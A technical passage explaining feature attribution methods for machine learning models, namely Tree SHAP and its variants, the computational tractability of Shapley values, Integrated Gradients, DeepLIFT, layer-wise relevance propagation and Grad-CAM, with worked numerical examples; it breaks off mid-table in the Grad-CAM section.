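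Kernel SHAP would need more computation than Tree SHAP on the same ensemble, and its answer would still have sampling error. With 2,000 masks and 100 reference inputs, it would run 200,000 altered inputs through 1,000 trees, which takes about two billion steps.

### Later speed-ups

Several later algorithms compute the same path-dependent scores faster. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reorganises the polynomial arithmetic to reduce the number of steps per tree from L·D² to L·D, with no extra memory. An earlier algorithm, Fast TreeSHAP v2, also takes L·D steps per prediction, but it first prepares a table of L·2^D numbers for each tree. At depth 10, the table has about a million entries, and a simple count of steps suggests that it saves time overall only after about a hundred predictions. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) extends the polynomial method to interactions among any number of features.

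*QuadraSHAP* (2026) replaces the count by mask size with an integral. If every other feature is present with the same probability t, averaging a feature's effect over t from 0 to 1 gives its Shapley value. For x1 in the example, the average of 0.8·(1 − t) + t is again 0.9. For any leaf, the expression to average is a polynomial in t, so evaluating it at a few well-chosen points gives the exact result. The number of points is half the number of distinct features on the path, rounded up, so a path with ten features needs five points, however many features the model has.

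### Two variants and a reversed ranking

The branch weights in the example come from the tree itself, so this variant is called path-dependent. The other variant, called interventional, takes the values of absent features from a set of reference inputs, as Kernel SHAP usually does.

A tree that splits on x2 first computes the same function as the tree in the example. The data treat the two features alike, so a training algorithm has no reason to prefer one tree to the other. Yet their path-dependent scores at (1, 1) differ:

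| | Path-dependent, x1 split first | Path-dependent, x2 split first | Interventional, either tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, none present | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Output, x1 present | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output, x2 present | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Output, both present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of x1** | **0.45** | **0.15** | **0.3** |
| **Score of x2** | **0.15** | **0.45** | **0.3** |

The reversal comes from the two middle rows. The tree splits on x1 first. When only x1 is present, the path-dependent variant weights the x2 = 1 branch by 0.8, the share of cases with x2 = 1 among those with x1 = 1, which gives the conditional average. When only x2 is present, it weights the x1 = 1 branch by 0.5, the share of all cases with x1 = 1, which gives the interventional average. The variant therefore mixes the two rules, and the order of the splits determines which rule applies to which feature. Using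 the conditional average throughout would give each feature 0.3, the same as the interventional scores.

In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They show that the path-dependent value function can differ from both averages even with unlimited training data, and that it matches the interventional average when the features are independent. In their own pair of trees, the ranking reverses for at least 27% of the data. Both trees fit the data about equally well, so training could have produced either one.

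This result is awkward because Lundberg and colleagues developed Tree SHAP to make tree attributions consistent. They wanted to replace the Saabas method, which follows the explained input down the tree and credits each split's feature with the resulting change in the average output. In their example, a model outputs a disease risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for anyone else, and the four combinations of symptoms are equally common. The tree splits on fever first, so for a patient with both symptoms the Saabas method gives fever 20 and cough 40. A second model adds 10 to the risk of every patient with a cough, and its tree splits on cough first. Although cough now matters more, its Saabas score falls from 40 to 25, while its Tree SHAP score rises from 30 to 35.

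The two variants of Tree SHAP agree in that example because fever and cough are independent. With correlated features, the path-dependent variant can fail in much the same way as the Saabas method. In the two-tree example, x1 has the same effect on the output in both trees, but its score falls from 0.45 to 0.15. The consistency theorem still holds, because it assumes a fixed value function, and here changing the order of the splits changes the value function.

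### How the interventional variant works

*Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains why this variant also avoids the exponential computation. For a single reference input, each mask sends a mixture of the explained input and the reference down the tree. The mixture reaches a given leaf only if every feature for which only the explained input fits the path is present and every feature for which only the reference fits is absent. Features for which both fit make no difference, and if neither fits for some feature, no mixture can reach the leaf. A leaf therefore acts as an AND condition, for which the Shapley values have a short formula.

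In the example, the output of 1 at the input (1, 1) divides as follows:

| Reference | Share of the data | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.3** | **0.3** |

The running time is O(T·L·R) for R reference inputs, so it doubles when the reference set doubles. A small set is faster, but the scores then depend more on which inputs happen to be in it. The variance of this sampling error is inversely proportional to R. According to Filom and colleagues, the SHAP library's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 reference inputs.

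They also avoided this trade-off for CatBoost, a library that builds symmetric trees, in which every split at a given level uses the same feature and threshold. In such a tree, all inputs that reach the same leaf have the same interventional scores. Their algorithm calculates the scores for each leaf once, using the counts of training data stored in the model, and saves them in a table. Explaining a new prediction then takes about log L steps per tree, or 8 for a tree with 256 leaves, compared with L·R, or 25,600 with 100 references. The scores also reflect the whole training set. Preparing the tables takes far longer than explaining one prediction, so the method suits a model that will stay in use. Trees from other libraries, such as XGBoost and LightGBM, can be rewritten in symmetric form, but the counts stored in the original tree are then not always enough to calculate the scores.

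### Which models allow exact Shapley values

Tree SHAP raises the question of whether similar shortcuts exist for other models. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Unless P = NP, no such algorithm exists for NP-hard problems or for #P-hard problems, which are at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

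In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved that when features are independent, calculating a model's Shapley values is as hard as calculating its average output, up to a polynomial factor. The Shapley values give the average output through completeness, since they sum to the output minus the average output. To get the Shapley values from average outputs, the proof groups masks by size, as Tree SHAP does. It shifts every feature's probability towards the explained value by a chosen amount, calculates the average output, and repeats this for several amounts. Solving the resulting linear equations gives the total output for each mask size.

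The average output is easy to calculate for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees, so their Shapley values are easy to calculate too. Calculating the average is #P-hard for neural networks with sigmoid units and, more surprisingly, for logistic regression. Logistic regression is hard because its last step turns a weighted sum, called the log-odds, into a probability. The log-odds are a linear function of the features, so their Shapley values are easy to calculate. Gradient-boosted classifiers also add up their trees on the log-odds scale, and Tree SHAP is exact for scores on that scale.

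Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that when features are not independent, Shapley values based on the conditional average are #P-hard to compute on a finite dataset, even if the model simply returns one of its features. The difficulty comes from the data, because the scores depend on how each of the exponentially many sets of features predicts that one feature. Tree SHAP was originally meant to compute these conditional scores for trees, so no fix could make it do so exactly in polynomial time unless P = NP.

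Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compared the three rules for absent features:

| Model | Fixed baseline | Interventional average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, single trees, regression ensembles | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial for independent features, NP-hard on a finite dataset |
| Tree ensembles that vote on a class | Hard | Hard | Hard |
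| Neural networks with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The polynomial-time results for the fixed baseline and the interventional average hold for finite datasets and also for hidden Markov models, distributions in which unobserved states link the features. A user could therefore fit such a model to the data and still compute exact interventional scores, whereas Tree SHAP needs a list of reference inputs.

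SHAP scores are harder to compute when a forest's trees vote than when their outputs are added, because a vote can encode a hard logic problem. The proof takes a formula with m clauses and builds one tree for each clause. A tree votes yes if its clause is true and an extra feature is 1. Another m − 1 trees always vote no, so a yes majority requires all m clauses to be true. With a baseline of all zeros, the extra feature gets a positive score only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula, so a fast way to calculate the score would also be a fast way to determine whether the formula can be satisfied. Forests that average class probabilities don't have this problem.

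These worst-case results apply to exact scores, and sampling can still give useful estimates for a neural network. But *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) proves that even approximating the scores is intractable for some classes of models, while models compiled into certain logical circuits allow exact calculation.

### Uses on medical data

Lundberg and colleagues demonstrated Tree SHAP on NHANES I, a US health survey. They trained a survival model of 7,000 trees with a maximum depth of 3 on blood tests and other measurements from 9,932 people followed for up to 20 years. They then explained each person's predicted risk of death and plotted everyone's attribution scores together.

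Age had the largest effect. Systolic blood pressure had a large effect only for the minority of people with high readings, a pattern that a single average would hide. Extreme values of several measurements greatly raised the predicted risk, but no value lowered it by as much. High blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people than in older people. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that it may be less surprising in old age, or that it takes years to cause fatal complications. The scores describe the model and not the disease, so they cannot be used to tell which explanation is right. The final model was trained on everyone in the dataset, so the plots do not show whether the patterns hold for new patients.

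*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), published in a journal in 2020 as *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, extended the approach to three medical problems, including mortality and chronic kidney disease. The mortality model again showed rare risk factors with large effects. The researchers used attributions to find which features were making the predictions of a model in use at a hospital worse over time.

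Clinical researchers have since used TreeExplainer, the software version of Tree SHAP, in many prediction studies. *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay* uses it to show which patient data led to each recommendation. *Integrating the Hospital Frailty Risk Score into Explainable Machine Learning*, a Chilean study of older adults with pneumonia, uses it to explain the mortality predictions of the most accurate of several models, both for individual patients and for the whole population.

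Few studies check whether such explanations help anyone. In *Supporting long-term condition management*, clinicians and data scientists discussed plots from a model of 12-month mortality. They judged its workings biologically plausible and saw no obvious bias. Such a discussion can catch a glaring error but can miss errors that look plausible. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviews 169 studies of AI for kidney disease, which was also the field of one of the three original demonstrations. Only 16 of the studies reported any explanation method, seven of them used SHAP, and the explanations rarely had clinical validation.

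## Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and relevance propagation in neural networks

Neural networks have no equivalent of Tree SHAP's fast algorithm, and their exact Shapley values usually take too much computation. But a network is differentiable, and anyone who has the model can inspect its layers, which allows two faster ways of dividing its output among the features. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) start at the output and divide it among the neurons of each layer in turn until they reach the input.

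### Integrated Gradients

The slope at the explained input can be zero even when a feature matters a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although x accounts for the whole change from the baseline x = 0. Integrated Gradients therefore uses the slopes all the way from the baseline to the input:

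φi = (xi − bi) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (b + α·(x − b)) dα

Here b is the baseline and α is the fraction of the distance covered. The integral is the feature's average slope along the straight line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature moves.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let h(α) be the model's output at fraction α of the way. The chain rule gives its slope:

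h′(α) = Σ (xi − bi) · ∂f/∂xi

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the scores sum to h(1) − h(0), the function's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. The function must be continuous, and differentiable almost everywhere, as ReLU networks are.

The worked model, 2·x1 + 4·x2·x3, has slopes of 2, 4·x3 and 4·x2. For the input (1, 1, 1), two baselines give these results:

| Baseline | Point at fraction α | Slopes there | Scores |
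|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (α, α, α) | 2, 4α, 4α | 2, 2, 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (α, 1, α) | 2, 4α, 4 | 2, 0, 4 |

With the baseline of zeros, the slope for x2 rises from 0 to 4, so its average is 2. With the other baseline, x2 stays constant, so the slope for x3 is 4 along the whole path and x3 gets the whole joint effect.

Completeness lets users add up attribution scores over groups of features. Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, such as a protein. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%. In a related network, several atoms in the same molecule got identical attribution scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. This led the researchers to a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine atom features with atom-pair features.

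### Steps and numerical error

Software approximates the integral in Integrated Gradients with an average over evenly spaced points, each of which requires one gradient calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the difference in output between the input and the baseline. A translation network needed 100 to 1,000 points because its output was highly nonlinear. The researchers advise users to compare the sum with the difference and add points if the two don't match.

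Accuracy also depends on where in each interval the slope is taken. Their formula takes it at the end, which with 25 intervals gives the worked model scores of 2, 2.08 and 2.08, for a total of 6.16. Taking the slope at the middle gives exactly 2, 2 and 2, even with a single interval, because the slopes of this model change at a constant rate. The scores can be wrong even when their total is correct, since an error in one feature can cancel an error in another.

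### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores account for nearly the whole output. The baseline should also contain no signal. Someone could alter a picture of a microscope slightly so that the network's score for "elephant" falls to zero, but if that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect it. For object recognition, a black image and an image of random noise both contain no signal, although black gives cleaner edges in the heat map.

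With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero even if the network relies on its being black, because its value doesn't change along the path from baseline to input. For text, an all-zero embedding is not a valid input, but it works reasonably well as a baseline because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms.

Other fields need different baselines. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) suggest in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that users choose a baseline by asking what they want to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they used either the typical frequency of each letter or the average result over several shuffled copies of the sequence. Sarpong and Commey add blurred images and paraphrased sentences as options.

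### Choosing a path

The path from the baseline to the input need not be straight, and its shape affects the scores. If x2 rises steadily from 0 to 1 in the worked model while x3 equals x2 squared, x3 lags behind and the scores are 2, 4/3 and 8/3, which still sum to 6. If x2 reaches 1 before x3 starts to rise, x3 gets the full 4. Sarpong and Commey list variants whose paths adapt to the model, pass through blurred versions of an image, or come from a generative model.

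All such path methods satisfy completeness and implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. An average over several paths can also do so, as the Shapley value does by averaging over all paths that change one feature at a time. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It proves four replacement characterizations, each for a defined class of methods. One combines linearity, completeness and the dummy property with a joint condition on symmetry and monotonicity.

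### Expected gradients and the link to Shapley values

Integrated Gradients agrees with the Shapley values on the worked model because the model is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed. In any such model, moving every feature a fraction t of the way from its baseline to its actual value gives the same output as the average over switching each feature on independently with probability t. Averaging a feature's effect over t then gives its Shapley value, which is how QuadraSHAP computes Shapley values for trees. The two methods can differ only if the output is nonlinear in a single feature, as it is for min(x1, x2).

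Expected gradients extends this link to the interventional average. It draws baselines from the data and averages the Integrated Gradients scores. The example data from the section on Kernel SHAP, in which x1 and x2 are always equal, contain four equally likely baselines:

| Baseline | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
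| **Average** | **1** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

The averages match the interventional Shapley values found there. In practice, each draw can combine one random baseline with one random point on the path, so it needs only one gradient, but the scores then contain sampling error from both choices.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation at the input with its activation at the baseline. It gives every connection a multiplier, the amount of change in one neuron per unit of change in the neuron before it. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a function of one variable, such as ReLU, the rescale rule divides the change in the output by the change in the input:

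m = Δoutput / Δinput

A feature's total multiplier is the product of the multipliers along each route from the feature to the output, summed over all routes. The feature's score is this total times the change in the feature. If Δinput is close to zero, the software uses the gradient to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

The network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) shows why finite changes help. At the input (1, 1) its slopes are zero, and removing either feature leaves the output at 1. Its activations still differ from those at (0, 0):

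| Quantity | At (0, 0) | At (1, 1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1 − x1 − x2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| r = ReLU(u) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y = 1 − r | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier from x1 to u is −1, from u to r it is −1/−2 = 0.5, and from r to y it is −1. Their product is 0.5, and x1 changes by 1, so its score is 0.5. The same holds for x2. Integrated Gradients also gives each input a score of 0.5, because the slope of y with respect to each input is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second.

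The rescale rule can still hide the output's dependence on an input. A network can calculate min(x1, x2) as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (1, 3) the ReLU outputs 0, as it does at the baseline (0, 0), so its multiplier is 0 and x1 gets the whole output of 1. Shrikumar and colleagues offer a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative changes to a ReLU's input separately. Here x1 changes the input by +1 and x2 changes it by −3. The +1 raises the ReLU's output by 1 if it is applied before the −3 and by 0 if it is applied after, so its average effect is 0.5. This leaves x1 and x2 with 0.5 each, the same as their Shapley values.

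RevealCancel did best in the DeepLIFT paper's main test on handwritten digits. The researchers erased up to 20% of an image's pixels, chosen from the attributions, to make a network read one digit as another. They also trained a network on simulated DNA to recognise when a sequence contained two short patterns together. Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and the rescale rule occasionally missed one of the patterns. RevealCancel corrected this when applied to the fully connected layer, but applying it to every layer added noise. The simulation is useful because the researchers knew where they had put the patterns, though both tests came from DeepLIFT's inventors.

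The scores from any complete method also depend on which output is explained. Suppose a classifier adds x1 and x2 to get its log-odds and turns the sum into a probability. With a baseline of zeros, the probability starts at 0.5. At (50, 0) it is almost exactly 1, and x1 gets a score of 0.5. At (100, 100) it is still almost 1, and each feature gets 0.25. The score of x1 has halved although its contribution to the log-odds has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the log-odds rather than the probability.

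Lundberg and Lee built Deep SHAP on DeepLIFT. It calculates Shapley values for small components of a network, turns them into multipliers and chains these back to the features. The result is exact for some networks but generally an approximation, because the Shapley values of a whole network are not always products of the values for its parts. For min(x1, x2), for example, if the components are single ReLUs, Deep SHAP gives the same scores as the rescale rule, 1 and 0, instead of the Shapley values of 0.5 each. Averaging over many baselines makes the total match the interventional average, but it doesn't remove this error.

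### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP divides the output itself, which it calls relevance, and does not need a second pass through the network for a baseline. Let zij be the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, its activation times the weight between them. The epsilon rule passes relevance back in proportion to these contributions:

Ri = Σj [ zij / (zj + ε·sign(zj)) ] · Rj

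Here zj is the sum of all contributions to neuron j, including its bias, the constant that the neuron adds to its weighted inputs. The small number ε prevents division by zero. Without ε, each layer would pass on exactly as much relevance as it received, counting the share assigned to biases.

The rule needs ε because large contributions can nearly cancel. Without it, two neurons that contribute 100 and −99 would receive 100 and −99 units of relevance from a single unit. A larger ε reduces these extremes but loses more relevance. With ε = 0.1, a neuron whose contributions sum to 1 passes on 91% of its relevance, while one whose contributions sum to 0.05 passes on 33%. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes the effect as favouring the stronger connections. Nyiri and Gibaru regard division by small values as the main drawback of existing rules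 (*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, 2025). Their alternative avoids almost all such divisions but conserves relevance only up to a constant factor.

When a network has biases, the LRP scores of its features may not sum to the output. For inputs of 0 and 1, a ReLU network can reproduce the worked model as 2·x1 + 4·ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1). At (1, 1, 1), the ReLU passes back 4 units of relevance. Its inputs are 1 from x2, 1 from x3 and −1 from the bias, so with a negligible ε they receive 4, 4 and −4. The features then score 2, 4 and 4, which sum to 10, and the bias's −4 brings the total to the output of 6. If the user leaves the bias out of the division, the features score 2, 2 and 2, which sum to 6.

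Gradient × input also gives the scores 2, 4 and 4. It matches the basic rule on any network of linear layers and ReLUs when ε is negligible and biases keep their share. The basic rule therefore has the same problem with flat outputs. In the network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the ReLU outputs 0 at (1, 1), so no relevance reaches either feature. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) notes that DeepLIFT and LRP coincide for ReLU networks with no positive biases when DeepLIFT's references are all zero.

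### Equivalent networks with different scores

DeepLIFT's multipliers depend on how a network arranges its calculation. This explains the different scores for the two equivalent networks in the opening section, f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)). At (3, 1), against the baseline (0, 0), the rescale rule works as follows:

| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the inner ReLU for x1 | 3 | 2 |
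| Multiplier of that ReLU | 3/3 = 1 | 2/3 |
| Change in the input of the outer ReLU | from −1 to 1 | from 0 to 1 |
| Multiplier of the outer ReLU | 1/2 | 1 |
| Score of x1 | 3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 |
| Score of x2 | −1 × 1/2 = −0.5 | −1 × 1 = −1 |

Both networks subtract 1 before the outer ReLU. f does this after combining x1 and x2, which reduces the multipliers for both, whereas g does it within the branch for x1, which reduces only x1's multiplier. This difference does not affect Integrated Gradients, because the output of both networks starts to rise halfway along the path.

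In this example, LRP's basic rule can satisfy completeness over the features or implementation invariance, but not both. If biases receive no relevance, LRP gives the same scores as DeepLIFT and violates implementation invariance. If biases keep their share, x1 gets a score of 3, x2 a score of −1 and the bias −1 in both networks. This satisfies implementation invariance, but the feature scores sum to 2 while the output is 1.

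### The case for propagation rules

The simplest argument for these rules is that they are fast. DeepLIFT computes activations for the input and the baseline, then runs one backward pass, whereas Integrated Gradients typically needs dozens or hundreds of gradients. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) uses both methods to score visual concepts and describes DeepLIFT as a single-point estimate that avoids the repeated gradient calculations.

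The other argument is that gradients are noisy, because the slopes of a deep ReLU network can change abruptly between nearly identical inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with ReLU(x − 10). As x passes 10, the output barely changes, but gradient × input jumps from 0 to just over 10 for x and from 0 to −10 for the bias. DeepLIFT's score for x rises smoothly from 0.

LRP's basic rule offers no such protection, but its modified rules do. The alpha-beta rule normalises positive and negative contributions separately, then subtracts β times the negative part from α times the positive part, where α − β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, it passes back only positive contributions. Large terms then cannot cancel, and the heat maps look much cleaner.

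### Rules that lose the later layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that these cleaner heat maps often contain almost no information about the network's last layers, which decide between classes. For one photograph, the positive-only rule gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

The cause is the repeated mixing of positive shares. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other. If the explained class puts all its relevance on the left neuron, the split after one, two and three layers is:

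- 60% and 40%
- 52% and 48%
- 50.4% and 49.6%

A class that starts on the right neuron gives the same numbers in reverse, so after three layers the two maps are almost the same. Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of non-negative matrices generally converges to a rank-1 matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same pattern. In a real network, this pattern depends on the input and the lower layers and need not be uniform. Once the product has converged, the top layers can change only the scale, which software usually removes when it draws the heat map.

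Negative shares can prevent this. If each neuron passes 150% to the neuron below it and −50% to the other, the difference between the two neurons doubles at every layer. The map still depends on the class, but it can become noisy because the scores grow to 4.5 and −3.5 after three layers, even though they sum to only 1.

Sixt and colleagues tested about nine propagation methods on two large image networks and a small one. They sent random relevance vectors back from the top of each network and measured how similar the results became. All the methods except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule converged to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The alpha-beta rule with α = 5 converged less strongly on one of the networks. When they changed DeepLIFT so that positive and negative contributions could no longer influence each other, it converged too.

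A common compromise uses the basic rule in the final dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. In tests on VGG-16, an image network with several dense layers at the end, the top layers could brighten or darken whole regions of the map but could not pick out different details. On ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, the compromise did not solve the problem.

### Replies and later evidence

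LRP's developers replied by questioning randomisation tests, which replace trained weights with random ones and check whether the heat map changes. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of pure noise do very well on these tests. They add that randomising one layer may leave much of a network's output unchanged if other connections bypass that layer. They accept that explanations should depend on the weights, but argue that the tests cannot rank the methods whose explanations do.

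In their own comparison, they replaced the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Several LRP variants did substantially better than gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. This is good evidence that LRP can find regions the network relies on, but it does not explain away the cat-and-spaniel result, which involved no random weights. A map can locate the main object in a photograph without showing why the network chose one class over another.

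*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) seemed to offer a stronger defence. It tested networks that answer questions about pictures of simple objects, where the relevant object is known. The positive-only rule highlighted the right objects well, and the researchers suggested that the convergence problem might matter mainly in very deep networks.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trained the same kind of network and compared 1,000 maps. The map changed when they asked a different question, but not when they explained a wrong answer to the same question. The network combines the question with the image features before its final layers, so the activations already mark the relevant objects. The map could therefore pass the test without explaining the answer.

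Deep Taylor Decomposition, the theory behind many LRP rules, derives each layer's scores from a linear approximation around a chosen root point. Sixt and Landgraf proved that if the root point stays constant near the input, the result is a form of gradient × input. If it varies with the input, the theory can justify any scores. The approximation also requires every root point to lie in the region where the network has the same slopes as at the input. In a small test network, only 39% of the root points chosen by one common rule had the same slopes.

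Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain why the maps look clear and why they depend only weakly on the weights. A ReLU switches off neurons whose weights point away from the input. If a rule also drops negative terms in the backward pass, the remaining weights add up to a vector that points roughly towards the input. They proved that the map approximates the input for a network with one wide hidden layer and random weights. They conclude that such maps show which input information the network uses and should not be read as feature scores. This interpretation is useful for images, but it gives up on dividing an output among its causes.

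### Current use

LRP remains in use despite these results, and which rule is used matters more than whether the method is called LRP. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies the epsilon rule at every layer with a fairly large ε of 0.1, and accurately describes the result as a smoother relative of gradient × input with an implicit baseline of zero. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses LRP to look for shortcuts in image classifiers. One test adds a watermark whose transparency depends on the class, and some models rely on it so heavily that they don't use the mouth to classify whether a person is smiling. Even a map that is insensitive to the class can reveal such a watermark, though it may not show which class the watermark supports.

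Implementation invariance remains a problem for newer rules. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines a rule for products that splits relevance equally between two factors. For x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), the rule divides the output of 24 into scores of 6, 6 and 12 if x1 and x2 are multiplied first, but 12, 6 and 6 if x2 and x3 are multiplied first. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain many such products.

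LRP has become easier to apply. Developers used to write rules for each architecture, but *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches the rules to the basic operations that deep-learning software already records for calculating gradients. Its title calls the method "model-agnostic" because it works on many architectures without separate code for each. The method still needs the recorded operations and activations, so it counts as model-specific in the two-by-two table.

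## Gradients, Grad-CAM and attention, whose scores do not sum to the output

Gradients, Grad-CAM and attention weights do not divide a total among the features, as Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and relevance propagation do. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes with a feature, measured at the explained input. Grad-CAM combines the patterns that an image network detects into a coarse heat map for one class. An attention weight is the share that a word gets when a language network averages its words together. Sarpong and Commey include gradients and Grad-CAM in their survey of additive methods, but neither calculation ensures that the scores add up to the output.

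The main attraction of these methods is that they need little computation. A gradient takes one backward pass through the network, Grad-CAM takes part of one, and the network calculates its attention weights anyway.

### What a gradient measures

A saliency map usually shows only the size of each pixel's slope, without its sign.

In the worked model, 2·x1 + 4·x2·x3, the slopes at (1, 1, 1) are 2, 4 and 4. They predict small changes well. If all three features rise by 0.1, the predicted increase is 1 and the actual increase is 1.04. The slopes are much less accurate over the whole distance to the baseline, where they predict a fall of 10 but the output falls by 6. The slope for x2 is calculated with x3 held at 1, and the slope for x3 with x2 held at 1, so each includes the whole joint effect of 4.

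Gradient × input has the same problem. It also gives 2, 4 and 4 here, so the term 2·x1 contributes 2 to the total and 4·x2·x3 contributes 8. In general, the total includes a product of k different features k times. The scores do sum to the output if the output grows in proportion to the input, as in a ReLU network without biases.

### Saturation

A feature's slope can also be too small to reflect its contribution. The previous section's network 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) equals min(1, x1 + x2), which is flat once x1 + x2 reaches 1. Both slopes are therefore zero at (1, 1), although Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.5.

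Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues write in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that multiplying the gradient by the input can address saturation. This doesn't work when the gradient is zero, because the score is then zero whatever the input is.

Probabilities saturate in the same way. When a classifier converts its log-odds into a probability p, the slope of that conversion is p·(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the gradients shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. Explaining the log-odds instead of the probability avoids this problem, but not the one caused by flat regions inside the network.

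The zeros at (1, 1) are correct for small changes, since changing either feature slightly would leave the output at 1. They mislead only users who read them as shares of the output.

### SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation

Gradients are noisy, so raw saliency maps often look like scattered dots. SmoothGrad makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each and averages their gradients. This takes one backward pass per copy.

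The averaging gives saturated features some credit, but the amount depends on the noise. For min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each feature moves x1 + x2 below 1 in about 8% of the copies. Both slopes are 1 there, so each feature scores about 0.08. Doubling the standard deviation raises both scores to about 0.24. On the worked model, SmoothGrad still gives 2, 4 and 4, because the noise averages out.

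VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average, so it measures how much a slope varies rather than the feature's effect. In the worked model, it would give x1 a score of zero because the slope for x1 is 2 everywhere.

Guided backpropagation produces sharper pictures by changing the backward pass. At each ReLU, it passes a gradient back only if the ReLU was active and the gradient is positive. For ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) at (1, 1), the gradient is (1, −1), but guided backpropagation gives (1, 0). The result is no longer the gradient of the network's output, and inputs that lower the output can receive a score of zero.

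### How Grad-CAM works

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) wanted maps that depend on the class being explained. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation highlighted almost the same details for the class "cat" as for the class "dog".

Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of a convolutional network. Each feature map is a grid that records how strongly one learned pattern, such as a pointed ear, appears in each part of the image. The last convolutional layer contains the most complex patterns that still have a position in the image. The method takes five steps:

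1. Run the network and take its score for the chosen class, before the conversion to a probability.
2. Calculate the slope of that score with respect to every cell of every feature map in the last convolutional layer.
3. Average the slopes within each feature map, which gives the map a single weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results.
5. Replace negative values with zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

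With y for the class score, A for a feature map and Z for the number of cells, the weight of map k and the final heat map are:

αk = (1/Z) · Σij ∂y/∂Ak,ij

L = ReLU( Σk αk·Ak )

The averaging in step 3 can move credit to the wrong place. Suppose that a network has two feature maps of three cells each and that its class score is a weighted sum of those six cells:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
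| Map A, activation | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Map A, slope | −1 | 7 | 0 |
| Map B, activation | 0 | 1 | 2 |
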